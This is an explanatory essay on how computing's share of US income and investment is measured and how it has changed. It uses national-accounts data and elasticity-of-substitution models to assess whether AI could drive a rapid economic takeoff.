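# Could AI quickly raise computing's share of the economy? The evidence and the growth models

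## What the computing share of the economy measures

The computing share of an economy is the part of its income, investment, spending or capital stock that consists of computers and software, measured at current prices. In the United States this share has stayed small while the quantity of computing has grown enormously. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. His chart shows that income from computers stayed at a few percent of total US income from 1985 to 2025.

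AI might change that. Jones describes it as the latest general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity or the internet, is used by most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Some people expect AI to spread far faster than its predecessors and speak of a "fast takeoff", which can have a technical or an economic sense. In the technical sense, AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability within months or a few years. In the economic sense, growth becomes explosive over a similar period, often with a threshold of 30% a year or more for world output. (Some theorists go further, to growth without bound in a finite time, and Aghion, Jones and Jones cite writers on this idea from as early as 1965.) The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows indicators of economic takeoff, and the lab's researchers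 think information technology would probably take a growing share of costs as one approached. A computing share that hardly moves is therefore some evidence against an approaching economic takeoff, though how strong that evidence is depends on which share is measured.

### GDP, value added and the danger of counting twice

The usual denominator is gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, defines GDP in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. "Final" excludes goods and services that other producers use up in production. BEA also gets the same total by adding up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus the goods and services it bought and used up (its intermediate inputs). Value added is also income, because it pays for labour and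 capital, along with some taxes.

Suppose that in one year a chip maker sells $100 of chips to a data centre. The data centre buys $10 of electricity and sells $60 of computing services to a bank, and the bank sells $200 of services to households.

| Firm | Sales | Inputs used up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Power company | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Data centre | $60 | $10 | $50 |
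| Bank | $200 | $60 | $140 |
| Total | $370 | $70 | $300 |

GDP is $300, the sum of two final purchases, $100 of investment in chips and $200 of household consumption. Adding the $100 of chips, the $60 that the data centre charges and the $60 of computing costs in the bank's prices would overstate computing's share, at $220 or 73% of GDP, by counting some of the same money more than once. The bank's $60 is the same $60 that the data centre charges, and the data centre charges it largely to recover what it paid for chips.

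A sound count measures computing at only one point in the chain. Investment in computing is $100, a third of GDP. If the data centre pays $10 in wages, its hardware earns $40 in income, or 13% of GDP. Both shares are unrealistically high because this economy contains little besides computing. Adding them together would count the chips twice. GDP is "gross", meaning that statisticians do not deduct the wear on the chips, so the chips enter once as investment in the year of purchase and again, gradually, through the data centre's earnings over their working life.

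BEA staff handle AI in the same way. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125, with $25 of value added at the AI provider and $75 at the software company.

How spending on computing enters GDP also depends on the buyer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy distinguish three cases. A household that subscribes to ChatGPT is consuming, and its payment enters GDP directly. An AI company that rents cloud capacity to train a model is investing in research. A car maker that runs its production line on AI from a data centre is buying an intermediate input, which counts in GDP only as part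 of the price of the cars. Carpinelli and her co-authors know of no data on how computing services divide between final and intermediate use.

### Four versions of the share

The computing income share is the part of value added that goes to the owners of computer hardware and software, in any industry, as a return on those assets. It includes the return on a bank's own servers but not the wages of the people who run them. This version bears most directly on takeoff, because the takeoff argument is about income moving from workers to the owners of machines. The estimate also depends on the definition used. It ranges from 3 to 4.5% of value added in Jones's 2026 chart, but from 2 to 3.2% of GDP in an October 2025 version, in slides from the Hoover Institution (2025). Much larger figures usually measure something else. BEA's estimate for the "digital economy", which Highfill and colleagues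 give as 10.0% of GDP in 2022, is the value added of a group of activities, including wages.

The numerator of the investment share is purchases of new hardware and software. Carpinelli and colleagues put technology investment at about 4% of US GDP in 2025. The figures come out every quarter, so a boom shows up early in this measure. Imports make the share harder to interpret. US imports of computers, peripherals and parts amount to more than half the value of investment in information-processing equipment, and BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. If the chips in the example above had come from Taiwan, investment in computing would still be $100 and computing income still $40, but GDP would fall to $200.

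The spending share is a looser measure that includes everything households, firms and governments pay for computing, including cloud rental and subscriptions. It therefore mixes final and intermediate purchases. In the example, spending totals $160 for the chips and the data centre's fees, but part of that is double counting. Strictly speaking, this measure is a ratio to GDP, not a share of it.

The last measure, the capital-stock share, is the value, at current cost, of the computers and software already in place, relative to other capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks information-processing equipment as a share of all private business equipment, and software as a share of software and research together. Neither denominator includes buildings, so neither percentage is directly comparable to a share of GDP.

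These versions can differ for mechanical reasons. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Karl Whelan, 2000), a Federal Reserve paper on the US national accounts, notes that computers make up a much larger part of investment than of the capital stock. When the stock of a good grows quickly and wears out quickly, firms must buy a lot each year relative to what they already have. If the stock of computers grows 30% a year and loses 20% to wear, firms must buy the equivalent of half the existing stock every year. If the stock of offices grows 2% and loses 3%, they must buy only a twentieth.

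None of the four isolates AI. The US accounts have no line item for it, as Highfill and Samuels acknowledge in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

### Why shares use current prices

The quantity of computing has grown explosively, but using it as the numerator of computing's share causes problems, because it has to be added to the quantities of everything else. Statisticians estimate the quantity by adjusting computer prices for quality. When a machine twice as powerful sells at last year's price, they record that the price of computing has halved and the quantity per machine has doubled.

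Jones illustrated the problem in a 2002 Economic Letter of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The example is an economy that makes only computers and oranges, where people always spend half their income on each. Computer output rises 10% a year and orange output never changes. After fifty years, computer output is 117 times as large and would make up 99% of all output at first-year prices, even though people still spend half their income on oranges.

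Real data give equally odd results. Whelan calculated US growth for 1998 at the prices of various earlier years. Growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices, and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing was more expensive in earlier years, so using older prices gave its growth more weight in the total.

BEA replaced fixed prices in 1996 with chain-weighting, which updates the prices every period. This gives sensible growth rates, but the inflation-adjusted components no longer add up to the inflation-adjusted total. Dividing "real" computer investment by "real" GDP therefore gives a number that can in principle exceed one. BEA's *Chained-dollar estimates*, another glossary entry, warns against using such figures to calculate shares, and BEA's older page *Did You Know?* identifies computers as a case where they mislead.

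The error can be large. By Whelan's figures, information-processing equipment rose from 7% of US equipment investment in 1970 to 50% in 1998 when measured in 1992 prices, but from 22% to 34% in dollars actually spent. Only the dollar figures show how firms divided their budgets, though they also depend on what the category includes. When BEA began to treat software as a capital asset in 1999, the dollar figure for 1998 rose from 34% to 44%.

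### From a stock of computers to an income

Most computers earn no visible rent, because the firms that use them also own them. Economists therefore work out what a machine would have to earn in a year to be worth owning:

*rental cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − expected price change)*

Suppose a $1,000 computer loses 20% of its value to wear each year, the interest rate is 5%, and the price of an equivalent new machine is expected to fall 20% over the year. The owner gives up $50 in interest, loses $200 to wear, and loses another $200 because next year's buyers can get the same capability for less. The formula subtracts the expected price change, so an expected fall adds to the cost. The computer must therefore earn $450 a year, which is its rental cost. For $1,000 of office building, with the same interest rate, 3% wear and a price that rises 2% a year, the rental cost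 is only $60. Multiplying the rental cost per computer by the number of computers gives computing income, and dividing that by GDP gives computing's share of income.

Computers therefore make up a much larger share of income than of the capital stock. But most of that income only replaces the value that the machines lose. Of the $450, only the $50 of interest is a return in the narrow sense. The result also depends on a guess about how fast people expect prices to fall. If the economist assumes 10% instead of 20%, computing income drops by more than a fifth, even though the machines haven't changed. Depreciation here must include only wear and breakdown, because adding obsolescence would count the price fall twice.

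Market rents can be well above this cost. Carpinelli and colleagues price a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. At the example's rate of 45% a year, the rack would need to earn about $2 million a year, plus about $0.2 million for running costs. Cloud providers quoted between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. Quoted prices overstate what the owner collects, because large customers negotiate and no rack is in use every hour. Still, a gap this large suggests that racks are scarce, and while they are, the rental-cost formula will understate what AI hardware earns.

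### How fast a share can grow

The arithmetic of a rising share is short. Each year the share changes by the ratio of two growth factors, both in current dollars:

*new share = old share × (1 + growth of computing) ÷ (1 + growth of GDP)*

For small growth rates, the share grows at roughly the sector's nominal growth rate minus that of GDP. The sector's nominal growth depends on both quantity and price. Suppose firms buy 50% more computing each year while its price falls 30%. Their spending on computing grows by only 5%, since 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. If nominal GDP also grows 5%, the share stays the same.

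Whether cheaper computing raises total spending on computing depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one.

If GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars and spending on computing grows 8% a year, computing's share of the economy takes about 82 years to rise from 3% to 30%. It takes about 17 years if spending grows 20% a year, and about 6.5 years at 50%. A tenfold rise within a decade is thus arithmetically possible, but only if spending keeps growing at something like the highest of these rates for most of that time.

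The 6.5-year case assumes that total GDP grows 5% a year, which requires the rest of the economy to shrink in dollar terms once computing's share passes 10%. Computing is part of GDP, and above that share its 50% annual growth alone adds more than five percentage points to GDP growth. If the rest of the economy grows 5% a year instead, computing's share takes about 7.4 years to reach 30%, and by then GDP would be growing at more than 18% a year in current prices.

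## What happened to the computing share between 1960 and 2022

As shares of the US economy, business investment in computing and the income attributed to computers both peaked around 2000, and neither had returned to its peak by 2022. The investment share had climbed for four decades before 2000. Jones's series for the income share starts only in the mid-1980s, so it omits most of that period, which limits what one can conclude from it.

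### The income share since the mid-1980s

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the numbers behind Jones's chart. It uses Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data on the income earned by information technology (IT) as a percentage of value added in American private business. This share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, and has fallen to 3.0% since 2000.

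Owners of computers still earned more dollars in 2022 than in 2000. The US economy, measured in current prices, was about 2.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2000, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* series. If private business grew at the same pace, income from computers rose by roughly 75%, while all other income rose by more than 150%.

Private business excludes government, households and non-profits, and it produces about three-quarters of GDP. That probably explains the lower range on the slides of Jones (2025), because a peak of 4.3% of that three-quarters is 3.2% of GDP.

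BLS estimates this income from rental costs, so the level of the series depends partly on how fast computer prices fall in official price indexes.

### The price of computation

The standard long history of the price of computing is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He collected prices and performance data for 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to microprocessors. He measures computing power in multiples of the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

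No single test works for every machine in the series, so Nordhaus compared the early ones by how long they took to add. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk was six times as fast with its adding machine as without it. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory and other features. For later ones, he used the benchmark programs that computer scientists run to compare machines. Linking these measures gives the cost of a standard bundle of calculations, though the bundle changes over the series from ledger sums to complex programs.

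By this measure, performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. Nearly all the gain came after a break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war.

The price of the information-processing equipment and software that businesses buy fell roughly 76% between 1947 and 2017, or 2% a year, which is far less than a trillion-fold drop. This estimate comes from dividing the growth in spending by the growth in quantity. Businesses' annual spending in dollars rose about 450-fold, while the quantity they bought each year rose about 1,900-fold, according to BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*.

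Some of this gap may be error in the official prices, because Nordhaus found much larger price declines than official statistics report. But the two series also measure different things. Nordhaus counts only calculations and leaves out the cost and productivity of software, input and output devices, and data transmission. Although a single calculation is now almost free, a firm that wants a payroll system still has to pay for all of these, including software written by people whose wages rise over time.

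### Forty years of rising investment, then a plateau

BEA's *Private fixed investment* series shows how much businesses spent each year on information-processing equipment and software. The table compares this spending with BEA's GDP figures for selected years, both in current prices.

| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 1976 | 32.7 | 1.7% |
| 1984 | 121.5 | 3.0% |
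| 1995 | 253.8 | 3.3% |
| 2000 | 450.6 | 4.4% |
| 2005 | 445.6 | 3.4% |
| 2010 | 533.9 | 3.5% |
| 2022 | 1,079.4 | 4.1% |

The category is much wider than computers. In 1960 it consisted almost entirely of telephone equipment, instruments, office machines and similar goods. BEA's separate series for computers and peripheral equipment shows firms buying them at an annual rate of only $215 million in the third quarter of 1960, less than a twentieth of the category's total. Because computers started from such a small base, their own share must have risen much more steeply than the share in the table.

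The share grew fastest between 1976 and 1984, by about 7% a year. At that pace, a tenfold rise would take 34 years. A tenfold rise within a decade would require growth of about 26% a year, and the share never sustained a rate close to that between 1960 and 2022.

The dot-com boom added another 1.1 percentage points to the computing share in five years. Expectations were much higher. In 2000 John Chambers, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, told the World Economic Forum that the internet would form half of GDP by 2010, according to the Gulf Times column *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*. IT investment then fell 14% in two years and did not pass its 2000 level in dollars until 2006. After that it grew at about the same rate as the economy or slightly faster.

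Jones and Tonetti argue that the fall in computing's share of income since 2000 is expected if σ is below one, so that an input loses share as it gets cheaper. The longer record seems less clear-cut, because computing also got cheaper in the 1970s and 1990s, when its share rose. Their model can accommodate both periods, since automation raises the share of income going to machines while improvements in existing machines lower it. On that reading, computers spread to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the fall in price before 2000, but not afterwards. The fall since 2000 is therefore evidence about the balance between these two forces, which has changed before.

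### Why published shares range from under 1% to 10%

For the years around 2022 one can find all of the following described as computing's part of the economy:

| Measure | Level | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 0.7% of GDP | Investment in physical infrastructure for computing, average for 2015–2022 |
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% of GDP | Investment in equipment, including communications gear and instruments |
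| Software | 2.3% of GDP | Investment in software, bought or written in-house |
| Computing income | 3.0% of private-business value added | Estimated earnings of IT capital in any industry |
| Digital economy | 10.0% of GDP | Value added of digital activities, including wages |

The lowest figure comes from Isabel Juniewicz of the research organisation Epoch AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) counts computing's physical infrastructure and leaves out software. Software accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the 4.1% investment share. BEA puts 2022 investment in information-processing equipment at $478 billion, which leaves about $601 billion, or 56% of the total, for software.

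Wages account for much of the gap at the other end. In Jones and Tonetti's data, labour received 59% of value added in computer and electronics manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, and 53% in publishing, the industry that includes software. If the whole digital economy divides its income in about the same proportions, the owners of capital receive only 4 to 5% of GDP. Their capital includes buildings, telephone networks and much else besides computers. The computing income share excludes the income from these other assets but includes the income from computers in banks, shops and hospitals, whose output is outside the digital economy.

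The investment and income shares are better compared by direction than by level, because the income series probably covers fewer assets than BEA's broad investment category. In 2022 firms invested 4.1% of GDP in equipment and software, while computers earned 3.0% of private-business value added, or only about 2.3% of GDP. If both figures covered the same assets, owners would have been investing far more in them than they earned from them since at least 2000.

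Cloud computing also shifts hardware investment from one industry to another. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, from the economics newsletter The Overshoot, explains that BEA counts a business's purchase of an asset as investment if the business will use it in production for more than a year. A firm that replaces its own servers with a monthly cloud subscription stops investing in hardware, and the cloud provider invests in its place. This changes the shares of particular industries, but not necessarily the national total.

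### A small share and a large contribution to growth

US productivity grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the previous twenty years, and economists attributed much of the increase to computing. Syverson (2026) gives the computer as one example of a general-purpose technology that accelerated productivity. Such findings come from growth accounting, which divides output growth into the contributions of labour and capital and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP).

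Computing contributes in two ways. Firms that buy computers give each worker more to work with, and this adds the following to the growth of output per hour:

*computing income share × growth of computing capital per hour worked*

If computing capital earns 4% of income and the amount per hour worked grows 20% a year, it adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. The firms that make computers also become more productive, and economists estimate this effect by multiplying the industry's share of output by its TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in computer and electronics manufacturing at 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. If that industry makes up 2% of the economy, it adds about 0.26 points a year. That could account for about a fifth of TFP growth in private business, which averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

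*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) applies this method to American businesses outside farming. Output per hour grew about 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.1% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6% from 2004 to 2012. Counting both effects, IT contributed about 0.8 percentage points of this growth in the first period, 1.5 in the second and 0.6 in the third. IT therefore accounts for about half of the acceleration and slightly more than half of the slowdown.

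Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, give IT an even larger role at first, attributing nearly 60% of US productivity growth between 1995 and 2000 to it. That share was less than 40% between 2000 and 2006, when other factors kept productivity growing fast. Europe had no comparable revival, and Van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, found that IT capital contributed less to growth there than in the United States.

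These estimates assume that a computer adds to output exactly what it earns for its owner. If firms also learned from each other how to use computers well, those gains would be counted in TFP, and the estimates would understate computing's contribution. Computing added a percentage point or more to annual growth while its income share stayed at or below 4.5%, because the quantity of computing was growing so fast. A flat share is therefore no reason to expect little from AI. But the whole revival added only about 1.5 points a year, far from growth of 30%.

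### Could mismeasurement hide a rising share?

Official statistics might understate what computing has contributed since 2000. Errors in price indexes are the most familiar possible explanation, but they can't hide a rise in the investment share, which depends only on the dollars that firms paid.

The income share is more vulnerable, because the rental cost includes the expected fall in price. The $1,000 computer in the earlier example had to earn $450 a year when prices were falling 20% a year. If the official index shows prices falling only 5% a year, the estimate for the same computer drops by a third, to $300. The computing income share fell by slightly less than a third, from 4.3% to 3.0%. A slowdown in measured price declines could therefore produce most of the fall in the share by itself, whether or not actual price declines slowed.

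The official price index for processors may have missed some of the fall in prices. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) found that the index had nearly stopped falling by the early 2010s, although prices adjusted for performance were still falling rapidly. Correcting an error like this would raise the computing income share, but probably not by much. If hardware earns half of the 3.0%, and its income should be 50% higher, as in the example, the share rises to 3.75%, which is still below the peak. (Total value added would not change, so the extra income would come out of the estimated returns on other capital.) Price errors may have exaggerated the decline since 2000, but they would have to be implausibly large to hide a doubling of the share.

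Free digital services raise a different problem, because GDP leaves out the benefit users get from services such as search engines and online maps. Computing income already includes what servers earn from the advertising that funds these services. Counting the missing benefits would double the computing share from 3% to 6% if they were worth a little over 3% of value added, which isn't absurd for services that people use for hours every day.

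But those benefits are not income for the owners of computers. They go to users, who also get more from many other products than they pay for. Someone whose life is saved by a cheap course of antibiotics gains far more than the price of the pills. If we counted the unpaid benefits of computing, we would also have to count those of medicine and lighting, and computing's share of that larger total might be higher or lower than 3%. Free services are a good reason to think that GDP understates living standards, but a much weaker reason to think that computing takes a growing share of income, which is what matters for an economic takeoff.

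How statisticians classify assets may be a more serious difficulty. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues report that the income shares of software-related assets are rising, which seems to contradict Jones's chart. Both findings can be right if hardware's share of income has fallen by more than software's has risen, or if the two sets of economists define software differently. For example, a firm's customer data may generate substantial income, and whether it counts as computing is partly a matter of definition.

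## Why cheaper computing can lower its share

Whether computing gains or loses share as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists usually calculate the size of the effect with a constant-elasticity model, in which σ stays the same however far prices move.

### From price to share

Suppose firms produce with computing and a bundle of all other inputs, such as labour, buildings and other machines. In a constant-elasticity model, the cheapest mix satisfies

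*quantity of computing ÷ quantity of other inputs = constant × (relative price)^(−σ)*

where the relative price is the price of computing divided by the price of the other inputs. If it falls 1%, firms use about σ% more computing relative to everything else. Multiplying both sides by the relative price turns the quantities into spending. If computing's share is s, the other inputs receive 1 − s, and therefore

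*s ÷ (1 − s) = constant × (relative price)^(1 − σ)*

The relevant price for computing's share of income is the rental cost of computers. It can fall relative to wages even when computer prices stay the same, because wages may rise.

The table applies the formula to a share of 3% and a hundredfold fall in the relative price.

| σ | Relative quantity of computing | s ÷ (1 − s) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
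| 0.5 | 10 times as large | One-tenth | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 times as large | Unchanged | 3% |
| 1.25 | 316 times as large | 3.2 times as large | 9% |
| 2 | 10,000 times as large | 100 times as large | 76% |

If the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its former level and σ is 0.5, firms use ten times as much computing, so relative spending on it falls tenfold. When σ is one, the rise in quantity offsets the fall in price, so computing's share stays the same however far the price falls.

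Even with σ above one, the share may rise slowly. For the share to go from 3% to 50%, s ÷ (1 − s) must rise from 0.031 to 1, or about 32 times. If σ is 2, computing's relative price must fall about 32 times, which takes about 10 years at 30% a year. If σ is 1.25, the price must fall by 32 to the fourth power, or about 1.1 million times, which takes about 39 years at the same rate. At that rate, raising the share from 3% to 30% within a decade requires σ of about 1.7.

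AI prices may be falling faster than that. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate that the price of using leading AI models, adjusted for capability, fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026. At that pace, the tenfold rise would still require σ of about 1.5. Their estimate is based on only 19 model releases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 56% a year.

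### Automation pulls the other way

The formula holds the division of work between computers and people fixed. When computers take over a task from people, the constant in the formula rises, and computing can gain share even if σ is well below one.

Suppose a firm pays clerks $2 to process an invoice. A computer could do it for $3, and that cost falls 30% a year. After one year the computer costs $2.10 per invoice and the firm keeps its clerks. After two years it costs $1.47 and the firm switches. With a million invoices a year, spending on computing for this task jumps from nothing to $1.47 million. A year later the same work costs $1.03 million. Automating the task raises the firm's computing bill once, and each later fall in price lowers it unless the firm processes many more invoices.

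Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out this race for a whole economy. In their model, machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. One unit of capital (K) or labour (L) performs one unit of a task. If σ between tasks is 0.5, their equation becomes

*machine income ÷ labour income = (β ÷ (1 − β))² × (L ÷ K)*

For other values of σ, the exponent on the first term is 1/σ and the exponent on the second is (1 − σ)/σ.

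Suppose machines do half of all tasks and there is four times as much capital as labour. Machines then earn 20% of income. If capital grows to nine times labour and machines take over no new tasks, their share falls to 10%, because the same tasks now use far more machines and each one earns much less. To keep their share at 20%, machines would also have to take over another tenth of all tasks, raising β, the share of tasks they do, from 50% to 60%.

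The equation describes all machines, of which computing is a small part. Automation raises computing's share only when tasks go to computers rather than to other machines, such as forklift trucks. Computing can also gain share by taking over work from older machines, such as typewriters. The equation does not determine which force is stronger. Aghion and his co-authors point out that this depends on how quickly automation proceeds, and that economists know too little about that pace to say.

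### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand. This is part of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the standard example of a shrinking industry, and hairdressing illustrates the opposite case. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but hairdressers' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave for other work. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to food and manufactured goods. If people keep buying about as many haircuts, spending shifts towards them, even though hairdressing has improved least.

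This also slows growth, because each activity contributes to the growth of total output in proportion to its share. If an activity that makes up 10% of the economy grows 20% a year and everything else grows 1%, the total grows 2.9%. Once the fast activity has shrunk to 1% of the economy, the total grows only 1.2%, even though the technology is improving as fast as before.

Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to AI by treating the tasks that people still do as the slow activity. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and eventually do almost everything. Yet the capital share levels off at around one-third, and workers earn the other two-thirds of income from an ever-smaller set of tasks. They write that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In Jones's example from research, computers invert matrices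 very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

### The gain from infinitely productive machines

How much would the economy gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks? Jones and Tonetti answer this by splitting all tasks into two groups, those that machines will perform with infinite productivity and those that stay as they are. In a constant-elasticity model, output Y depends on the output of the two groups as follows:

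*Y^((σ − 1)/σ) = improved-task term + unchanged-task term*

Under perfect competition, each group of tasks earns a share of income equal to its term's fraction of the total. If the tasks to be improved earn a share s, the term for the unchanged tasks is 1 − s of the total.

Each term contains the group's output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. This power is negative when σ is below one, so as the output of the improved tasks goes to infinity, their term goes to zero. What remains on the right is a fraction 1 − s of the original total. Solving for output gives

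*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to two cases. One is software, which they put at about 2% of GDP. The other is all cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they assume is half of labour income, or one-third of GDP. The table gives the gain in output for three values of σ.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (one-third of GDP) |
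|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They prefer a σ of 0.3, for which they report a cognitive gain of 18%. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches one, so the conclusion that infinite productivity would add little depends heavily on σ being well below one.

In this extreme case, the improved tasks receive no share of income because their term in the equation has gone to zero. Computing therefore earns nothing, even though it raises output as much as it can.

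The software figure probably understates how much software work there is, because it is roughly the publishing industry's share of GDP and leaves out the many programmers who work for banks, retailers and manufacturers. But doubling the share to 4% only doubles the gain, to about 4% when σ is 0.5.

More importantly, the formula assumes that people replaced by machines stay idle. In the cognitive case, they are half of the workforce by income. If they could all do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, they would double the labour available for those tasks. The gain would then rise from 19% to about 48% with σ at 0.3, and from 50% to 100% with σ at 0.5. Retraining half the workforce without losing productivity is implausible, so the true figure would lie in between. Even the higher figures are one-off gains, which would amount to explosive growth only if they arrived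 within a year or two.

The calculation also assumes that the list of automated tasks stays fixed. Infinitely productive software would presumably spread to work that people and other machines do now, which would push computing's share up while falling prices pushed it down.

### Estimates of σ

Economists have estimated σ between capital and labour far more often than σ for computing. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, puts σ between capital and labour at about 0.5, using data on 61 private American industries from 1987 to 2021. Young also summarises two surveys of earlier work. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, and three-quarters were below one. Young puts that survey's central estimate at about 0.5 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results,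 while Jones and Tonetti cite the same survey for 0.3. Knoblach and colleagues concluded from 2,419 US estimates that σ plausibly lies between 0.45 and 0.87.

Prices and quantities alone cannot separate σ from automation, which is a problem for all such estimates. In Young's data, capital per unit of labour grew 1.7% a year, while wages rose only 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. If firms were responding only to that change in relative prices, σ would be about 1.9. An estimate of 0.5 is possible only if something besides prices, such as automation, also led firms to use more capital.

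Young calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for the measured productivity of both capital and labour to have risen over the period. If σ is below one, the productivity of capital must have fallen, which seems odd for decades in which machines got much better. Automation may explain this, because when firms spread their machines over more tasks, each task gets less capital, and in a model with σ below one this appears as lower productivity. To tell the two apart, Young has to assume that random shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, and calls this assumption heroic.

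The same ambiguity affects computing. Suppose its relative price has fallen tenfold since 2000, while its share of income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. If nothing else changed, σ was about 0.84. If automation alone would have doubled s ÷ (1 − s) in that time, σ was about 0.54, and a larger contribution from automation would imply an even lower σ. So if the official data measured the decline in the share correctly, it is decent evidence that σ is below one but poor evidence of how far below.

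Bontadini and colleagues estimate σ directly for information and communication technology (ICT), which in their data means computers, communications equipment and software. They compare changes in prices and income shares across nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries, over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. Their σ is 0.82 between ICT and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and all other inputs. If the relative price fell a hundredfold, a 3% share would drop to 1.3% with the ICT value but to 0.2% with the software value. At 0.82, the price effect is weak enough for a modest amount of automation to cancel it.

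In a version with several kinds of capital, they find that a 1% fall in the price of ICT raises the quantity firms want by 0.58%, if output stays the same. A 30% price cut would then raise the quantity by about 23% and lower spending by about 14%. This is the closest thing here to an estimate of the demand for computing, but ICT prices in their data were falling only 0.6% a year, so applying it to falls of 30% or more a year is a large extrapolation. When they simulate a 10% annual fall, ICT's share of income reaches zero within thirty years. That result is hard to take literally, but it shows the direction their estimates imply.

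Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* also uses European data, but finds that σ with labour is above one for ICT and intellectual property together and below one for traditional capital. The results may differ partly because intellectual property covers more than software, and because Jerbashian measures substitution with labour, whereas the value of 0.82 is for substitution with all other inputs combined. If Jerbashian is right, cheaper computing would shift income away from workers even if the set of automated tasks stayed the same.

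### Why the estimates differ

Part of the variation reflects how long firms have had to respond. A hospital that gets cheap software for reading scans can't make much use of it until it has changed its record-keeping, retrained staff and decided who is responsible for mistakes. Bontadini and colleagues say firms build organisational capital through such changes, and expect estimates made while this is still happening to understate the eventual response. They average their data over most of a decade to reduce this problem. They also suspect that official statistics miss some of the fall in AI prices and much of the cloud computing that firms rent. Both omissions would bias estimates of σ downwards.

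Estimates of substitution also depend on the level at which economists measure it. A computer may completely replace a person within a single task, even though there may be little substitution between tasks. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of a video of people dancing, which requires both dancers and computer code. Software might write all of the code, but more code does not make up for missing dancers. An estimate for a whole industry mixes the two kinds of substitution, and nobody can separate them without data on individual tasks.

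Jones and Tonetti argue that the σ between tasks must be lower than the one economists observe between capital and labour, because cheaper machines also lead firms to automate more tasks. They therefore treat the usual estimates as an upper bound and choose 0.3. The argument is weaker for an estimate like Young's, which already attributes much of the shift between tasks to changes in measured productivity. Young's 0.5 may be close to the task-level value, and using it instead of 0.3 in the cognitive-work example would raise the gain from 19% to 50%.

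σ can also be higher for the whole economy than for a single industry, because cheaper computing lowers the price of products that use a lot of it, such as video streaming, and people then buy more of them. The estimate of 0.58 leaves out this effect because it holds each industry's output constant. The effect is small for most products, since computing is only a few percent of their cost, but it could be large for AI services.

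Past estimates may also not apply to a future with much better AI. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Barnett's forecast that abundant remote work by AI would raise output enormously. The forecast uses a σ far above one between remote and non-remote work, but the post argues that even a high σ in today's economy would not rule out a bottleneck later. For example, a restaurant can easily replace some of its waiters' work with online ordering, but once every order is online, it still needs someone to cook.

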